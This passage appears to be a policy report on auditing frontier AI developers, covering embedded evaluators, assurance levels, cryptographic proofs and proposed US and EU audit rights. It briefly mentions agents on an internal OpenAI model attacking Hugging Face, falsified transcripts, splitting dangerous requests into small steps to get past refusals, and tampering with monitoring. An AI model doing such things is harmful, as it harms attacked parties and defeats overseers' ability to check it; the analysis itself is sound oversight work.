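In mid-November OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) had made the case for such arrangements, arguing that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo had an interest in this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack supports the argument because the main model involved was never meant for release.

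The table compares the new agreements with the two earlier arrangements.

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with one researcher from Redwood | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Seven questions about one incident | Continuing assessment of risks | Agreed with each assessor |
| Access | Six days on site, with records on request | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Embedded, within the agreed scope |
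| Redaction | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Agreed categories, as interpreted by Anthropic | Confidential information |
| Publication | After several rounds of comments from OpenAI | No veto for Anthropic | By the assessors, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Payment | No fee; free use of models | No fee for METR's November report; free use of models | METR's standard policy is to take no payment |
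| Ending | OpenAI decided whether to extend the visit | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | No law obliges OpenAI to continue |

Using four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on one organisation's judgment, but it could also make each assessor easier to replace. An agreed scope limits assessors more than it may appear to, as the August investigation showed. A company can admit them to its offices and still keep them from examining the most important question. Anthropic's arrangement seems better in this respect because METR's staff can look around in much the same way as the company's own assessors.

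Delaying an assessment's publication can matter as much as redacting it. If assessors find a serious fault in a model a week before its release, and OpenAI asks them to wait a month before publishing, customers will already be using the model when they learn of the fault. A short delay is easier to justify when the fault is a security hole that attackers could exploit before OpenAI repairs it.

Anthropic appears to accept that voluntary access is not enough. It aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

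## Proposals for a right to audit the developers of large neural networks

The assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are there at the companies' invitation. An audit right would require a developer to admit auditors even if it didn't want to. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which 48 researchers published in January 2026, is the most detailed plan for what such auditors should examine. Some of the researchers work for METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to carry out many of the audits.

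The plan applies to developers whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the most capable ones. Auditors would check how well a developer controls four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harm that results from how people use AI, such as emotional dependence. The plan does not cover companies that only use other developers' models. A bank that builds a lending system on a large language model would need a separate audit, which the researchers consider fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

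### Auditing the company as well as the model

An accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the company. Developers keep many versions of their models, and the public one may be the safest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit of its products could have missed the danger. Developers also change the filters and tools around a model after an audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may help with them when other software splits the work into many small steps. A company with a well-protected public service may also store its model weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the filters.

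*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors examine the developer's computing hardware and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as its models and the software around them. Hardware records can reveal models that the developer has not disclosed. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records account for 60 million chip-hours of work and 9 million of idle time and repairs. The auditor would want to know how the other 3 million were used, because they could be enough to train an undisclosed model.

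### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything, so the plan defines four levels of assurance. At lower levels, the auditor takes more of the company's claims on trust. The researchers stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
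| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, records of training and computing, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights of every model, the training data, and any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and physical tests of chips | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

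A level 1 auditor might find no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Outsiders would learn little from this finding about the rest of the company. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. Only a level 3 auditor could state that the company had carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size.

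The researchers recommended level 1 for every developer the plan covers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of 2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon. METR's work inside Anthropic, which used staff interviews and internal data, already resembles level 2 in some ways, though it has no legal backing.

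At any level, an auditor's conclusion would apply only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and set of filters. If the developer significantly changed one of these conditions, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor reviewed the system again. By contrast, the EU's high-risk systems can undergo planned retraining without a new assessment.

### Staff, documents and refusals

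Auditors would read incident reports, risk assessments, minutes and records of decisions, and would interview the people who wrote them. The interviews matter because a complete document can still mislead. For example, a release checklist may show that the safety team approved a model, but the auditor would have to interview a member of that team to learn that the team had only one afternoon to decide.

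To protect the developer's secrets, auditors might work on its premises, use monitored laptops, or divide sensitive material so that no one person sees all of it. The developer would have to respect the auditors' secrets too, and could not look at their test questions or train on them without permission, since a model trained on the questions may pass only because of that training.

Under the plan, a lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company, and payment could not depend on the result. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The researchers want alternatives to company-paid audits soon because that arrangement has worked badly in other industries. They acknowledge that many of the people who understand these models hold shares in the companies that make them. Such people could still work on an audit in a limited role if they disclosed their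 holdings.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. If a developer withheld its computing records, for example, the auditor should not accept its claim that it had trained no secret models. The paper cites two accounting standards as precedents, but under those standards, an auditor who lacks evidence normally qualifies the opinion or gives none. When X's second auditor gave no conclusion on ten requirements, the public learned little. An adverse inference would be a stronger deterrent, but it could also punish a company with a legitimate secret, so the plan provides for arbitration.

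### Lessons from nursing homes and car inspections

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 systems of inspection and audit, such as those for organic food, nursing homes and company accounts. Its proposals apply to algorithms in general, including the hiring and welfare tools that *Frontier AI Auditing* does not cover.

Auditors in all the established systems can see confidential information, but people who study algorithms from outside often risk legal action. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University studying its advertising. Raji and colleagues propose that a professional body accredit auditors, including journalists, law firms and public interest groups, and that accredited auditors receive protected access. Anyone who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose the accreditation. Access can be indirect.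 When the American standards agency NIST tests face recognition, companies supply their software behind a standard interface, so NIST can run it without seeing the source code.

An oversight board would supervise the auditors and could choose or pay them. Good evidence supports making auditors financially independent of the companies they audit. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the firms they audited did. Car owners who can choose their own inspectors tend to choose lenient ones.

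The plan also includes a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help regulators decide what to audit. Complaints about American nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems in their streets, so a system that relied only on reports could neglect them. And, as in New York, people can't report a tool they don't know about. Raji and colleagues therefore want organisations to disclose publicly which algorithms they use, and they want a register of audit results so that companies can't hide bad results.

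### A prototype tried on two systems

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) turn such ideas into working materials. A chart shows who is responsible for what at each stage, and there are interview questions for everyone from executives to the people a system affects. The assessor then uses a rubric to grade how the organisation built the system and how well it works, and fills in a standard report with recommendations.

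The researchers tried the materials on a large private company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the method is usable in both settings and finds problems specific to each system. This is thin evidence, since the team was applying its own method and the experts mostly judged it from the outside. It is not yet known whether a second team would find the same problems, or whether organisations with better grades go on to do less harm.

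Kim and colleagues call their method assurance rather than auditing because it can begin during development and is meant to help the organisation improve. This is sensible, since problems are cheaper to fix early. But an assessor who has advised on a system may later have to judge the results of that advice, which is a conflict of interest. New York bars auditors from assessing tools they helped to develop, and a similar rule would be wise here.

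### Proving what a model computed without revealing it

A developer can let outsiders check some facts about a model without showing them the model. It first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about the weights but no longer matches if anyone changes them. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that the committed model produced a certain result or passed a certain test, without revealing anything else.

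As a toy example, suppose a lender gives applicants 3 points for each year in their job and 6 for each loan they have repaid, and keeps both weights secret. To make a weight's fingerprint, the lender raises 5 to the power of the weight, divides by 23 and takes the remainder. The fingerprint of 3 is 10, because 5³ is 125, or 5 × 23 + 10. The fingerprint of 6 is 8. The lender publishes the 10 and the 8 before it accepts any applications.

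It later tells an applicant with two years in the job and one repaid loan that the score is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12. The applicant can check this without knowing the weights, because adding weights corresponds to multiplying their fingerprints:

- 10 × 10 × 8 = 800, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23.
- 5¹² = 244,140,625, which also leaves a remainder of 18.

If the lender had secretly lowered the first weight to 2, the score would have been 10. Since 5¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 9, the applicant would have noticed the change.

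With a number as small as 23, anyone could find the weights by trial and error. Real systems use much larger numbers and mix a random value into each fingerprint. The toy version also reveals the score, and two applicants who compared scores might work out both weights. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by showing that a score was below the pass mark without revealing it.

For a neural network, the proof must cover every step of the calculation, and producing it takes far more computing than running the model. In 2024 zkLLM, a system developed at the University of Waterloo, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* concluded in January 2026 that such proofs were not yet efficient enough for practical use at scale.

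Auditors can reduce the time needed for proofs by requesting them for only a random sample of decisions. If a developer secretly used a different model for 5% of its decisions, an auditor who requested 60 random proofs would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of detecting it. At 15 minutes each, those proofs would take 15 hours. The developer would have to record all its results before it learned which ones the auditor had picked.

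Secure hardware offers a faster method. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can confirm which program it is running. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the test questions, and only the agreed results come out. Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems not in commercial use. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker.

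Either method shows which model ran and what it computed, but not why the model produced that result. A proof about the neural network used by the lender in the earlier sections would confirm the refused applicant's score of 1.20, but the applicant would still not know why two loans were worse than one or three.

Such a proof might have helped Houston's teachers, however. SAS could have used one to show that its secret formula produced each score from the recorded test results, without revealing the formula or any pupil's marks. The teachers would still have had to check that their own pupils' records were accurate.

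A proof also covers only what somebody has thought to ask about. It could supplement an investigation like the one at OpenAI, which uncovered the falsified transcripts only on an extra visit, but would be a poor replacement.

### What the law provides and what Congress may add

The European Commission has the strongest existing right to audit developers of large neural networks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is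 higher.

Nobody else can use this right, so a researcher or a rejected applicant who suspects a fault depends on the Commission to act. Article 92 doesn't mention a model's weights, although "other technical means" could presumably include them.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Like California's SB 53, it gives independent auditors no right of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that the two laws fully cover information security, only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover harms such as emotional dependence.

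The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would make audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those that have spent the most on AI over the previous 36 months. The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that large developers would have to undergo an independent audit every year and publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

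*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would provide for a licensed outside body to assess whether the very largest developers' safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. This is an important addition because a company can comply fully with a weak safety policy.

Federal audit proposals may override stricter state rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. The bill grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which met opposition from House Democrats within hours of its release in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft combined twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.

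OpenAI supports the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Kelley's (2026) *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for committee work on the bill in September. But none of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

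In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but objects that oversight will begin too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI support the point about records, since an auditor who arrives once a year depends on what the company's systems recorded months earlier.

### Objections and replies

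A level 2 audit costs at least $1 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on its models but a serious burden for a newcomer. One reply is that a single audit saves thousands of customers from doing their own checks. Another is that voluntary audits burden only the companies that agree to them, so a legal duty would at least spread the burden more fairly among competitors.

Companies worry more about leaks, although experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors can sometimes use more data instead of deeper access. Secure rooms and confidentiality agreements reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, because an auditor who works for several rivals cannot forget what the last one was doing. Such auditors could also spread better safety methods from one company to another.

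There may not be enough auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. It also suggests limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because small firms might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to compulsory state licences, which tend to reduce the supply of services. These measures will take time, and if a law requires deep audits before anyone can carry them out, the audits will probably be shallow.

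Shallow audits could be worse than none if people rely on them. The face recognition company Clearview AI boasted of being "100% accurate" under a civil liberties group's testing method, but that method didn't test whether the company had obtained its photographs lawfully. Stating the level of assurance would help readers judge an audit. In Burnat and Davidson's model of vendors and customers, customers monitor their systems less when independent audits reduce the risk of harm, which cancels part of the benefit. In the same model, liability for harm improves safety even when evidence of wrongdoing is weak, because a vendor can't escape liability by making its system hard to inspect. That is a good reason not to offer companies immunity in return for an audit.

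The hardest objection is that nobody has agreed what a developer must do to pass an audit. Even when rules are settled, inspectors can disagree about how to apply them. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, although training and peer review made them more consistent. Raji and colleagues suggest starting from existing law, for example by asking whether an advertising system violates the Fair Housing Act instead of whether it is biased. That works for discrimination, where the law is fairly well developed. Few such rules cover the dangers of the most capable models, so auditors would often have to measure a company against its own safety policy, which the company can rewrite. Some researchers want governments to set the acceptable level of risk and let private bodies work out how to meet it. *Frontier AI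 Auditing* mentions this idea without endorsing it.
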